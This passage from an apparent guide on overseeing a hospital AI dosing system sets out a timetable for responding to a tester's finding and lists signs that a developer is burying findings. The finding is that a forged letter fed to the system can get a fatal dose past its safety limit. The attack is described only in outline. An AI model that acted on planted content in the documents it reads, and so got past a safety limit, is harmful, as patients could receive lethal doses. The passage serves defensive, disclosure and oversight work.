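Suppose the testers find that a forged letter can get a fatal dose past the safety limit, and that the version on the wards has the same flaw. The group could follow this timetable, which meets the deadlines in its charter.

| Deadline | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Switch off letter-reading on the wards and preserve the system's records | Director of patient safety |
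| The same day | Tell ward staff, recheck current doses, and warn the supplier of any underlying model | Director and ward managers |
| Two working days | Answer the finding in writing, with separate ratings for ease of attack and harm | Head of the project; the lead tester and the outside doctor rate it |
| One week | Search past recommendations for signs that somebody has already used the attack | Security champion and a diabetes doctor |
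| 30 days | Test a repair against the attack and on 3,000 past records | Project engineers, then the outside testers |
| 90 days | Allow the testers to publish, without details that would help an attacker | Testers |

Preserving records comes before repair because a repair can destroy evidence. In a case Woods and colleagues describe, a hospital suspected that a doctor facing a malpractice suit had tampered with a life-critical device. The manufacturer found that someone had wiped the evidence of the patient's care but could not establish who, when or why.

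To search for earlier attacks, the group can take the 180,000 or so recommendations from ninety days of use, run each case again on the isolated copy with the letters removed, and list those where the dose changes sharply. Most of these changes will have an innocent explanation, such as a clinic's correct record of what a patient takes at home, so a doctor has to read the letters. If a letter looks forged, the group should call the police and tell the patient.

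If the repair isn't ready after 30 days, letter-reading stays off. The group shouldn't release a poorly tested version to meet the deadline, because a nurse can read the letters in the meantime. A flaw that could only make the screen load slowly wouldn't need the whole timetable, just an answer within the charter's ten working days.

### Signs that findings are being buried

A slow repair isn't necessarily a cover-up. Medtronic had to wait for regulators to approve some of its changes, and a careful developer may need weeks to test a new model. A board member or regulator should be more suspicious of these signs:

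- The developer rules out harm to patients before it has tried to reproduce the attack or spoken to the people who found it.
- Its answer concentrates on the reviewers' motives, or on how many security updates it has released, and not on the finding.
- It announces a repair without listing the reported flaws that remain.
- It closes a finding because it has advised users to be careful, but never checks how many followed the advice.
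- A contract or settlement would stop reviewers from telling a regulator what they know.
- The repair date keeps moving, and nobody records who moved it or why.
- The written finding becomes milder in each version of the report, while the evidence stays the same.
- The developer won't let the original testers try the attack again after the repair.

The last sign is the easiest to check. A developer that believes its repair works has little reason not to invite the testers back for a day.
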